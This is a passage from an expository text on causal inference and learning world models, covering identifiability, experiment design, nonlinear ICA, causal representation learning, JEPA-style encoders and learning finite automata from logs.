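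Data also cannot show that a system is one of the exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that if a causal hypothesis is strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual inferences, it cannot be statistically verified, even with experiments.

In their chapter, Bareinboim and colleagues summarise the theorem with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto, "no causes-in, no causes-out". The theorem is about whole layers and an unrestricted model class. A learner who already knows part of the causal graph can often answer a particular interventional question from observations, and the second half of the chapter covers when this is possible.

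### Actions never taken and causes never recorded

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a made-up medical case in which an observed association is badly misleading. The survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. Yet 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The doctors' knowledge of their patients was a confounder, because it made them good at picking out those whom the drug would help.

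Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that records of someone else's behaviour can fail to identify the effects of actions for two separate reasons. In Yu's setting, a robot learns from demonstrations. Each record contains the history $H$ available to the robot, the demonstrator's action $A$ and the outcome $Y$.

One reason observation can leave causal structure open is that the demonstrator may never take some action. Suppose the demonstrator always chooses action 0 and gets outcome 0. In one environment action 1 would also give 0, and in another it would give 1, but the records from the two environments are identical.

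The other reason is a hidden common cause, which can arise even when the records include every action. Suppose the demonstrator sees a fair coin toss $Z$, which the records omit, and always sets $A = Z$. In the first environment the outcome equals the action, and in the second it equals the coin toss. Either way, half the records show action 0 with outcome 0 and half show action 1 with outcome 1. But under $do(A = 1)$ the outcome is always 1 in the first environment and is 1 half the time in the second. These environments are the switch and timer models with the errors removed.

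Yu lists three standard conditions that together rule out both problems. Let $Y(a)$ be the outcome that would occur if someone set the action to $a$.

- **Consistency.** If the recorded action was $a$, the recorded outcome is $Y(a)$. This fails if one label covers different actions, for example if "switch on" includes half-presses that leave a loose contact.
- **Exchangeability.** Given the history, the action taken is independent of $Y(a)$. This fails if the history omits a confounder.
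- **Positivity.** Every action of interest has a non-zero probability in each relevant history. This fails for actions the demonstrator never takes.

Under these conditions, the observed frequencies equal the effects of intervening:

$$P(Y = y \mid h, do(A=a)) = P(Y(a) = y \mid h, A = a) = P(Y = y \mid h, A = a).$$

The first equality uses exchangeability, the second uses consistency, and positivity ensures that the records contain cases from which to estimate the result.

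In a version of the timer model, the switch and the lamp each match the timer only 90% of the time. When the switch is on, the lamp is lit 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the visitor also records the timer, they find that the lamp is lit 90% of the time when the timer is on and 10% of the time when it is off, whatever the position of the switch. Since the timer is on half the time, the visitor can correctly calculate, without touching the switch, that the lamp would be lit with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 under do(S = on).

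This works only because the switch does not always match the timer. In the original timer model it always does, so the visitor never sees the switch on while the timer is off, and recording the timer does not help. The same is true of Yu's coin. Recording $Z$ reveals the confounder, but the two environments still produce identical data because the demonstrator takes only one action for each value of $Z$. Recording more about why people act as they do can therefore turn a confounding problem into a positivity problem.

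*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses where robot data meet these requirements. Fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots do well, because the log contains all the information available to the controller when it acted. Video of people generally does not, because nobody recorded the actions and a separate learned program has to infer them from the images.

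### What one trial is worth

Yu also calculates how much a learner can lose by relying on demonstrations alone. A demonstrator always takes action 0, which pays 1/2. There are two possible environments:

| | Action 0 pays | Action 1 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable environment | 1/2 | 1 |
| Unfavourable environment | 1/2 | 0 |

The demonstrations are the same in both environments, so a learner that sees only them must behave the same way in both. Let $p$ be the probability that it takes action 1. Its *regret* is the best available average payoff minus its own. The regret is $(1-p)/2$ in the favourable environment and $p/2$ in the unfavourable one. The larger of these is at least 1/4 for every $p$, and it equals 1/4 only when $p = 1/2$. A learner that imitates the demonstrator exactly has $p = 0$ and a worst-case regret of 1/2.

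A single trial of action 1 reveals the environment. The learner can then take action 1 in the favourable environment and action 0 in the unfavourable one, with zero regret. This excludes the loss from the trial itself, which in the unfavourable environment yields 0 instead of 1/2. That loss soon becomes negligible if the learner faces the choice many times, but a learner that faces it only once has no later choice in which to use the result.

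Predicting the future does not by itself avoid the problem. Some robot systems first predict what the camera will show next and then choose an action that fits the prediction. Yu proves that, with unlimited data and perfect training, such a system takes each action with the same probability as a system that copies the demonstrator directly. It predicts the futures the demonstrator would bring about, so averaging over those predictions reproduces the demonstrator's action probabilities. Separating prediction from action choice may still help when data are limited. But to choose better than the demonstrator, a system has to predict what each candidate action would lead to, and its training data have to contain the information needed to make those predictions.

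### How many experiments a graph requires

An experimenter *randomises* a variable by setting it with a coin toss or something similar. If another variable then varies with it, the randomised variable must affect it, directly or through others. But randomising a variable cuts it off from its own causes, so the experimenter learns nothing about what normally affects it.

Eberhardt and colleagues show that when each experiment randomises at most one variable, $N-1$ experiments are enough to find any DAG on $N > 2$ variables. Randomising every variable in turn would take $N$ experiments, but the last is unnecessary because the others already show which variables are linked to the remaining variable, $X$. If randomising a linked variable affected $X$, the arrow between them points to $X$, and otherwise it points away from $X$. In the worst case, every procedure needs at least $N-1$ experiments,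 even if it chooses each one based on earlier results.

A lucky choice of first experiment can reduce the number needed. If the lamp trips both switches, randomising the lamp settles the graph in one experiment, since both switches follow the lamp and are independent given its state. Starting with a switch would take two experiments. Choosing the first experiment well is a separate problem, but even the worst case takes far fewer experiments than the textbook method of varying one thing while holding everything else fixed. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that the textbook method could take 295,245 experiments, while theirs takes nine.

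Randomising several variables in the same experiment reduces the number of experiments much further. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, prove that $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$ experiments are enough for $N$ variables, and in the worst case necessary. For 16 variables, that is 5 experiments instead of the 15 needed when randomising one variable at a time.

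One such design gives each variable a binary number from 0000 to 1111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on for all four digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. If the other responds, the first influences it. If it does not, there may be an arrow in the opposite direction or no link at all. A fifth round, using passive observation, shows which pairs are linked. This round is necessary because variable 1111 was randomised in all four experiments, so no other variable could affect it. If the equipment can randomise at most four variables at a time, the number of rounds rises to 7.

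The worst case is also rare. It arises if an adversary arranges the arrows after seeing the list of planned experiments, and real systems are not designed to thwart the experimenter. Hu and colleagues show that an experimenter who chooses which variables to randomise by coin toss needs only $\log \log N$ experiments on average, up to a constant factor. To see why, take a graph that links every pair and write its variables in causal order. The coin tosses divide this order into runs of neighbours that are either all randomised or all left alone. One experiment settles every pair in different runs, partly because arrows cannot form a loop. Only pairs within the same run remain open, and the longest run contains about $\log N$ variables. If the graph is itself random, the average number of experiments does not grow with $N$, and in their simulations one or two were typically enough for 15,000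 variables. Real systems may not resemble random graphs, however.

All of these results concern the number of experiments, not sample sizes. They assume that each experiment reveals the independences perfectly, however weak the effects. They also assume faithfulness and the absence of feedback, selection bias and hidden common causes. The general bounds further assume that the experimenter can randomise every variable.

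### Hidden causes and feedback

Eberhardt and colleagues knew that hidden common causes would raise these numbers. In their later paper, they conjectured that $N$ experiments on single variables, or $2\log_2(N)$ joint ones, would still be enough. For 16 variables, that would be 16 single-variable experiments or 8 joint ones.

Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, study graphs that allow both hidden common causes and feedback. Feedback is common in nature. For example, warming thaws permafrost, which releases gases that cause more warming. Xu and Zhang prove that, in the worst case, finding all the direct causes of a variable requires an experiment that randomises all of those causes together but not the variable itself.

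Suppose F affects Q, Q affects S, and each pair of these variables shares a hidden cause. The experimenter wants to know whether F also affects S directly. If F alone is randomised, S responds, but the effect may pass through Q. Normally one could check whether F and S become independent given Q. Here they stay dependent even if F has no direct effect, because Q is a collider between F and the hidden cause that Q shares with S, and conditioning on a collider creates dependence. Randomising only Q does not help either, since a hidden cause still links F and S. The experimenter has to randomise F and Q together.

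Suppose 16 variables have a causal order in which every earlier variable affects every later one, and hidden causes link every pair. Each variable after the first needs an experiment that randomises all the variables before it but not the variable itself. No experiment can serve two variables, because the experiment for the later variable randomises the earlier one. An experimenter who relies on independence tests therefore needs at least 15 experiments, however many variables each one randomises. The conjectured 8 is too few because hidden causes remove the advantage of randomising several variables together in this case.

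Independence tests also cannot detect a hidden cause shared by two variables when one affects the other, because the two are dependent with or without it. Xu and Zhang detect most such cases with a *do-see test*, which compares what happens when someone sets a variable with what happens when it takes the same value by itself. Suppose the timer sets the switch exactly, and the lamp copies the switch half the time and the timer the other half, with 90% reliability in both cases. In snapshots, the lamp is lit 90% of the time when the switch is on. When the visitor turns the switch on by hand, the figure is 70% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5). The switch affects the lamp, but less than it appears to in the snapshots, and the difference reveals the timer. Their method does not cover pairs of variables that affect each other and also share a hidden cause.

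### When observation is enough

Astronomers cannot move stars and economists can seldom randomize interest rates, so both rely heavily on observational data. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes causal inference as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. With the right additional assumptions, a learner can find causal directions without an experiment, but each assumption can fail in a different way.

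The shape of the noise can sometimes show which of two variables is the cause. Let $X$ and $E$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $Y = X + E$. A learner assumes that the effect is a multiple of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. If $X$ is the cause, the noise is $Y - X$, which is independent of $X$, as assumed. If $Y$ were the cause, the best-fitting line would be $X = Y/2$, and the noise would be $X - Y/2$. That noise is 0 when $Y$ is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when $Y$ is 0, so it depends on $Y$ and the learner can reject this direction.

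The method fails with normally distributed variables, because both directions leave independent noise. Xu and Zhang mention non-Gaussian noise and non-linear effects as two assumptions that researchers use to identify a unique graph. Researchers who assume non-linear effects usually also assume *additive noise*, $Y = f(X) + E$, with $E$ independent of $X$. A curved $f$ generally leaves independent noise in only one direction, even if the noise is normal. The conclusion can be wrong if the noise grows with $X$, if the instrument distorts its readings, or if a hidden cause affects both variables. If the noise is nearly normal, the directions may differ so little that the learner needs a very large sample to distinguish them.

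**Known time order.** An effect cannot come before its cause. If a learner knows the order in which all the variables take their values, and there are no hidden common causes, Markov equivalence is no longer an obstacle. For example, the six graphs that link every pair of three variables each correspond to a different one of the six possible orders. But order alone cannot rule out a hidden common cause, such as the timer with a slow connection to the lamp. Slow recording can also hide the order, or reverse it if one sensor reports later than another.

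In a **natural experiment**, events outside the system set a variable almost at random, as rainfall did for the supply of berries. In 1969 the United States began drawing birth dates in a lottery to decide the order in which men could be called up for the Vietnam War. Researchers could then compare the later earnings of men with early and late numbers. To attribute the whole difference to military service, they had to assume that the numbers affected earnings only through service. But some men with early numbers stayed in college to avoid the draft, which could also have affected their earnings. Natural experiments also mainly provide evidence about the people whose behaviour they changed, who may differ from everyone else.

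**Mechanisms that stay fixed.** A learner with records from several settings may assume that the mechanism from cause to effect is the same in all of them. Suppose that in a second month the switch is on 80% of the time instead of 50%. The lamp still matches the switch 90% of the time in either position, but when the lamp is lit, the switch is now on 97% of the time (0.72/0.74), up from 90%. Under the switch model, the only change is that the switch is on more often. Under the lamp model, both how often the lamp is on and how the switch responds to it must have changed, and the two changes must match exactly for the lamp to still match the switch 90% of the time in either position. The learner can reasonably reject the lamp model.

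The timer model, with a timer that is on 80% of the time, explains the second month as well as the switch model does. The assumption that the mechanism stayed fixed can also be false. If someone replaced the bulb between the two months, the lamp's response to the switch may have changed along with how often the switch is on, and a learner who assumed a fixed mechanism could get the direction of causation wrong.

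## Recovering hidden variables from raw observations

Drawing a causal graph over recorded variables assumes that someone has already listed the variables, but a camera records only pixels. For example, an overhead 64 × 64 image of a two-joint robot arm has 4,096 pixels, yet the two joint angles determine all of them. A learner trained to predict how a motor command will change the image would benefit from finding those two angles, which the data do not record.

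An observation is $x = g(z)$, where $z$ is the list of latent variables (the angles) and $g$ is an unknown function (the camera and whatever is in front of it). Most results assume that $g$ is invertible, meaning that two different states never produce the same image. This excludes variables such as velocity, which a single image doesn't show. The learner looks for an *encoder*, a function that turns each image into a short list of numbers, called the image's *representation*.

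### Independence does not fix the axes

If the latent variables are independent of one another, the learner could look for a representation whose components are also independent. This is called *independent component analysis*, or ICA. It can be used, for example, to separate two voices that two microphones have recorded together.

It fails in a very simple case. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

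$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$y_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $y$ has the same distribution as $z$. The same is true for every other angle, so no amount of data can show which axes are true. The choice of axes matters once someone acts, because a motor that raises $z_1$ by 1 and leaves $z_2$ alone changes both $y_1$ and $y_2$ by about 0.71.

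Other distributions can reveal the axes. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are uniform between −1 and 1, their values fill a square, and the rotated values $y_1$ and $y_2$ fill a diamond. When $y_1$ is close to its maximum, $y_2$ must be close to zero, so the two are dependent and the learner can reject the rotated axes. For linear mixtures, ICA works if at most one source is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) starts from this result.

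Cameras mix their sources nonlinearly, and a nonlinear function can rotate different points by different amounts. Suppose the sources are two independent standard Gaussians, and the function rotates each point about the origin by 180 degrees times its distance from the origin. Then (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5), and (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0). This winds the original axes into spirals, but the outputs are still two independent standard Gaussians, because each circle around the origin turns in place and the Gaussian density is constant along it. Non-Gaussian sources no longer help, because one can transform each source to have a Gaussian distribution, apply the same rotation, and then undo the transformation. The results are independent and have the original distributions, but each depends on both sources.

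Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that requiring independent outputs does not in general identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture, because infinitely many solutions satisfy that requirement (*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, 2022). The Darmois construction produces one by setting $y_1$ to the rank of $x_1$ among all its possible values and $y_2$ to the rank of $x_2$ among the values it takes for that $x_1$. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that this yields independent components even if the sources were dependent, so independent outputs are not evidence of independent sources.

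The result also applied to *disentanglement*, a popular research programme of the 2010s that trained networks on unlabelled images, hoping that each number in the representation would follow one factor, such as an object's position or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that disentanglement without labels is impossible unless assumptions are built in about both the models and the data. In their experiments, the methods achieved the properties that the training objectives rewarded, but there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

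### Labels and time

The order and units of the latent variables are arbitrary, like the numbering of the red and blue blocks. The usual goal, according to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), is therefore to recover the variables up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one. To do this, a learner needs more than independent images.

An *auxiliary variable* is a label or other side information recorded with each observation. Suppose the two Gaussian sources come from two sessions, and in the second session the variance of $z_1$ is 4 instead of 1. The covariance of $y_1$ and $y_2$ in that session is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they can't be the independent sources. This argument assumes that the mixing is the same in both sessions and that the sources are independent within each. For nonlinear mixtures, the label must change the sources in more ways than this, but *Finite-Sample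 Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) credits auxiliary variables with resolving the problem that Hyvärinen and Pajunen found.

The order of observations in time can also determine the rotation. If $z_1$ has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value and $z_2$ has a correlation of 0.5 with its own, then $y_1$ has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 with the next value of $y_2$. The true axes have no such cross-correlation. But if both sources change at the same rate, the cross-correlation is zero at every angle, and the rotation remains undetermined.

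### Interventions on unknown targets

Neither approach suits latent variables that affect one another, because it would be wrong to look for independent variables in that case. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover both the variables and the causal graph that connects them, usually from several datasets collected under different interventions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) studies a very general version in which the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, the causal mechanisms can take any form, and the datasets are not labeled with the variable each intervention changed.

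Their main theorem requires two datasets for each latent variable, both from *perfect* interventions, which cut the variable off from its usual causes, for example by randomising it. We need to know which datasets form a pair, but not which variable each pair belongs to. The two interventions must also differ enough that the ratio of the variable's densities under them strictly rises or strictly falls across all its values.

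To see how a pair helps, suppose that one dataset draws a latent variable $v$ from a bell curve around 1 and the other draws it from a bell curve around 0, both with variance 1. The camera and all the other mechanisms are the same in both, so they cancel when the learner compares how common an image $x$ is in each:

$$\ln \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \ln \frac{e^{-(v-1)^2/2}}{e^{-v^2/2}} = v - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

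The learner can therefore recover $v$ from the images without knowing what it represents. It repeats this for every pair to recover all the variables, then uses the independences among them to recover the graph. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, faithfulness and a known number of latent variables.

With only two hidden variables, ordinary observations and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover them, provided that the mechanisms before and after the interventions do not match in a finely tuned way. von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this case on 50 simulated systems. In most of them, the model with the correct graph and intervention targets fitted new data best, and only that model recovered the variables. Recovering only the graph may require less. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions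 under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough, even if the number of hidden variables is unknown.

Imperfect interventions are generally not enough to recover the hidden variables. Let $V_1 = U_1$ and $V_2 = V_1 + U_2$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent noise terms. An intervention that changes only the distribution of $U_2$ leaves the influence of $V_1$ in place. The true model, in which $V_1$ affects $V_2$, then fits the resulting images no better than a model whose variables are $U_1$ and $U_2$ and whose graph has no arrows.

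Even the full set of perfect interventions does not determine the order of the variables or the scale of each one, and von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no interventional data could. A learner therefore cannot predict how many degrees a joint will turn, but it can identify which variables affect which. It can also identify how strong each effect is, if strength is measured by how much the distribution would change if the causal arrow between two variables were removed.

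### When a joint-embedding predictor recovers the state

Some systems now built as world models instead use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to related views, such as two frames of a video, without reconstructing pixels. An encoder could meet this goal by giving every image the same representation. A version called LeJEPA prevents that by also pushing the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

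Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain conditions this recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. The variables must be independent standard Gaussians, and the second view must come from the first by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable. Motion of this kind is *isotropic*, meaning that it favours no direction. The proof compares how well different features of the state carry over from one view to the next. With $\rho = 0.95$, a latent variable has a correlation of 0.95 with its later value, its square has one of $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, and a suitable cubic feature has one of $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. Any curvature in the representation therefore makes the two views less alike, and the best encoder is linear.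 This excludes the spiral, which passes the Gaussian requirement but carries over less well.

The rotation from the first example remains because all the variables change at the same rate. Klindt and colleagues contrast this with an older theory of slow features, which requires different rates and recovers the individual variables. The rotation is harmless for some purposes. They prove that a planner whose objective depends only on distances, such as the distance to a goal, chooses the same actions in the rotated coordinates as in the true ones. They also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent latent variables, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear result.

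In simulations that met the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect with up to 2,048 latent variables. $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear fit explains, stayed above 0.999. A harder test used Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, with 100,000 pairs of 64 × 64 images per condition. In the isotropic condition, the pairs of joint angles followed the equation above. In the other, they came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets.

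| Training pairs | $R^2$, angles to representation | $R^2$, representation to angles |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, $\rho = 0.30$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Isotropic, $\rho = 0.99$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | shoulder 0.71, wrist −0.03 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | shoulder 0.80, wrist 0.78 |
| Goal-directed, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | shoulder 0.55, wrist 0.77 |

(A negative score means that the fit did worse on new images than guessing the average.)

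The goal-directed data broke several assumptions. The policy favoured two wrist positions near the joint's limits, so the wrist angle was not Gaussian, and the two joints changed at different rates. Consecutive frames were also nearly identical. With $\rho = 0.999$, a linear feature correlates across frames at 0.999 and a squared one at 0.998, so training only weakly favours the linear one. At an interval of 64 frames, the changes in wrist angle were again far from Gaussian, and recovery was best at intermediate intervals.

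Klindt and colleagues conclude that exploration resembling an isotropic random walk is better for this kind of training. The scores are less direct evidence for this than they appear. In the isotropic condition, the researchers sampled the joint angles and rendered the images, so no agent explored anything. They also scored every encoder on images with Gaussian joint angles, which matched the isotropic training data, so some of the gap may exist because the test images were unfamiliar to encoders trained on goal-directed data. Because the goal-directed data violated several assumptions at once, the test cannot show how much each one mattered.

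### Which actions identify the dynamics

The LeJEPA theorem says nothing about actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* adds them, in a world where the next state is

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \text{noise},$$

with Gaussian states, actions and noise. The encoder and an action-conditioned predictor together recover the state, $A$ and $B$, up to one shared rotation or reflection, if two conditions hold.

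One condition on the representation depends on how much of the variance in each direction of the state's next value can be predicted from the current state and action. The smallest predictable share across directions must exceed the square of the largest. If the largest is 0.6, the smallest must be above 0.36. Otherwise, the encoder might do better by representing the square of an easily predicted variable than a poorly predicted variable. In experiments that varied the smallest share from 0.1 to 0.6, errors fell smoothly through 0.36, so the condition is sufficient, but falling below it does not cause sudden failure.

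The other condition is that the actions vary in every direction *within a given state*. For example, if a single variable follows $z_{t+1} = 0.3 z_t + 0.5 a_t$ plus noise and the policy always chooses $a_t = z_t$, the predictors $0.3z + 0.5a$, $0.8z$ and $0.8a$ make identical predictions on the logged data. But in state 1 with action −1, they predict −0.2, 0.8 and −0.8. This is the positivity problem from robot demonstrations, and it arises even though the actions vary widely over the whole log.

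A little randomness in the actions makes the dynamics identifiable in principle, but identifying them in practice is still hard. Suppose the action in each state varies around its usual value with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the predictor has the wrong coefficient for departures from the usual action, the resulting squared error on the log is proportional to $\sigma^2$. On actions whose departures have a standard deviation of 1, the squared error is $1/\sigma^2$ times as large, which is 25 times for $\sigma = 0.2$. The error can be this much larger, but a trained predictor may do better.

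The experiments used two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear observation functions (including a spiral) and 100,000 transitions per run. The overall spread of the actions stayed the same, and only their variation within a given state changed. With no such variation, the predictor was accurate for the policy's own actions but badly wrong for others, and a planner that chose among 210 action sequences missed its goals by a wide margin. When the actions varied freely, the planner's error fell almost to zero. All these tests satisfied the linear Gaussian assumptions, so they do not show how well the conditions apply to a real robot.

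### What counts as intervening on a hidden variable

The theorems about interventions assume that a dataset came from an intervention on one latent variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that this is unclear until someone specifies which real actions count as which interventions. In their example dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, $A$ and $B$, and Sofia is sure that $A$ causes $B$. She tells him to set $B$ to 5 and predicts that $A$ will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something after which $B$ is always 5 and $A$ is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well. He tries other actions until one leaves the distribution of $A$ unchanged, and she declares her model confirmed.

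Someone who believed that $B$ causes $A$ could have dismissed that last attempt in the same way, by saying that Omar had interfered with $A$. If an action counts as an intervention only when its result matches the model's prediction, every model that fits the passive data passes every test. Jørgensen and colleagues also show that four reasonable-looking rules lead to this circle when combined:

- An action that produces the result predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
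- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates new dependencies, beyond those the graph allows, doesn't count as an intervention.

The problem is worse for latent variables. A visitor who presses a switch can see that their hand is not touching the lamp, but a learner cannot see whether a motor changes one latent variable or two. That depends on the representation, as the 45-degree rotation showed, and the learner is still trying to find the representation. Assuming that each intervention has a single target therefore largely determines which variables the learner chooses.

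One reply is that people routinely intervene on hidden variables. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives drugs, surgery and radiation as examples, along with groups of genes that act together as one variable. These examples show that actions can affect hidden variables, but not that a given drug changes only one. The same review says that the targets are usually unknown.

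Jørgensen and colleagues consider dropping the first of the four rules and counting only perfect interventions. A model then fails if an action has a result that no perfect intervention could produce. They use this to reject a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease, when the real causes are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. The same total can contain different amounts of each, so changing LDL alone alters the relation between the total and the disease, which should stay fixed if the model is right. But this approach can also reject a model that describes all the data correctly, when an action controls one variable completely and another only partly.

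Researchers can also use a protocol or background knowledge to decide before an experiment what an action will count as. Jørgensen and colleagues think that much successful science already relies on such restrictions without stating them, and that a test of a causal model always depends on them. If Sofia had agreed beforehand that a particular procedure would count as setting $B$, she could have been wrong.

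A controlled world model avoids much of the difficulty by taking the recorded action as an input. Rotating the state changes $A$ and $B$ but not the predicted image after a given motor command, so the learner can test its predictions without identifying which hidden variable the command sets. This works only for kinds of action in the log. Predicting what an unfamiliar tool will do still requires knowing which hidden variables the tool will change.

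## Environments with hidden states and memory

The theorems about recovering joint angles assume that a single image shows the whole state. In many environments it shows only part of the state, and the learner has to infer the rest from the history. For example, suppose a lamp has a red and a green button. Red switches the lamp on and off. Pressing green while the lamp is lit turns it off and locks it, and red then does nothing until someone presses green again. Green has no effect when the lamp is dark and unlocked. A dark lamp may therefore be locked or unlocked, and red turns it on only if it is unlocked.

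This lamp is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a finite number of internal *states*. Each button press is an *input*, which moves the machine from one state to the next, and the light is its *output*. An automaton whose output depends only on its current state is a *Moore machine*, after the mathematician Edward Moore. A table is enough to describe one:

| State | Lamp | After red | After green |
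|---|---|---|---|
| Off | dark | On | Off |
| On | lit | Off | Locked |
| Locked | dark | Locked | Off |

Automata are much simpler than most real environments, but researchers have proved for them how much an experimenter can learn that an observer cannot.

### Moore's sealed machines

In 1956, Moore imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and watch its output but cannot look inside. Two states are *distinguishable* if some sequence of inputs produces different outputs depending on which of the two the machine starts in. Off and Locked are distinguishable because pressing the red button turns on the lamp in only one of them.

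Suppose the lamp's maker used an extra relay, so the lamp has two Off states. It enters one when red switches it off and the other when green unlocks it. The lamp is dark in both, red turns it on from either, and green leaves either unchanged. No sequence of presses can distinguish them, so a model can merge them into one state without changing any prediction.

Someone who knows a machine's design can find all such mergers by sorting its states into groups. They first group the states by output, then split any group in which a button takes two members to different groups, and repeat until no group splits. Locked starts in the same group as the two versions of Off, but leaves it in the first round because red takes it to a dark state. The two versions of Off stay together. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, so if two states of an $n$-state machine are distinguishable, some sequence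 of at most $n-2$ presses separates them. Once they drop any states that no sequence can reach, the groups form the smallest machine with the same behaviour, which is unique except for the names of its states.

Even if every pair of states is distinguishable, the experimenter may be unable to find out which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates Moore's theorem that such machines exist and compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in which measuring a particle's position disturbs its velocity. Four states are enough:

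| State | Lamp | After red | After green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dark | D | C |
| B | dark | A | C |
| C | dark | D | D |
| D | lit | B | B |

If the lamp is dark, the machine is in state A, B or C. Pressing red sends both A and C to D, and nothing the experimenter does afterwards can show which of the two the machine started in. Pressing green sends both A and B to C. Each button separates some pairs of states but makes another pair permanently indistinguishable. An experimenter with two identical machines in the same state could press red on one and green on the other, but with one machine can try only one button from that state.

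### Learning from someone else's log

Suppose the learner has only a log of somebody else's presses and the resulting outputs. If that person never pressed green while the lamp was lit, the lamp never locked, and the learner cannot tell from the log that it can. Even with a varied log, the learner still has to compute a machine that fits it. A natural aim is to find the smallest one, since a machine with a separate state for every moment in the log would fit but predict nothing. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, credit Gold and Angluin with proving in 1978 that finding the smallest machine is NP-hard.

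A later proof by Zhang, which Dumitru and colleagues review, shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses graph colouring, a classic NP-complete problem. One version is scheduling a school's exams in as few time slots as possible when two exams that share a student cannot be in the same slot. The corresponding machine has one button for each exam and one for each clashing pair. Its lamp starts lit, and in the log, pressing any exam button turns it off. If history and physics clash, the log also records that pressing "history" and then "history–physics" lights the lamp, but pressing "physics" and then "history–physics" leaves it dark. The history and physics buttons must therefore lead to different states, while the buttons for exams that don't clash can lead to the same state. A machine with $K+1$ states fits the log exactly when $K$ time slots are enough, so a fast method for finding the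 smallest machine would also quickly find the smallest number of time slots.

Approximating the smallest machine is also hard. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee a machine whose size is bounded by any fixed power of the smallest machine's size. Dumitru and colleagues prove that the original problem remains NP-complete even when the data is a log of one unbroken run of a machine with two buttons and one lamp. An engineer who has a trace of one run of a program and cannot restart it faces this kind of problem. Whether approximation is also hard for a single run is still open.

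The problem becomes easy if the log contains the result of every sequence of button presses up to a sufficient length. With two buttons and a length of 20, that is about two million sequences. If even a small fixed fraction of them is missing, the problem is NP-complete again.

Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* proves that learning to predict a finite automaton's outputs from random examples is at least as hard as breaking a public-key cryptosystem, even if the learner doesn't have to produce the smallest automaton, or any automaton at all. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose a small automaton contains the key and decrypts single bits. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many bits as she likes, and each one gives her an example of an input to the automaton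 and its correct output. If a fast learner could use these examples to predict the outputs for new inputs, she could use it to read other people's messages. The proof concerns the worst case and depends on the cryptosystem being secure, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

### L\*: learning from chosen inputs

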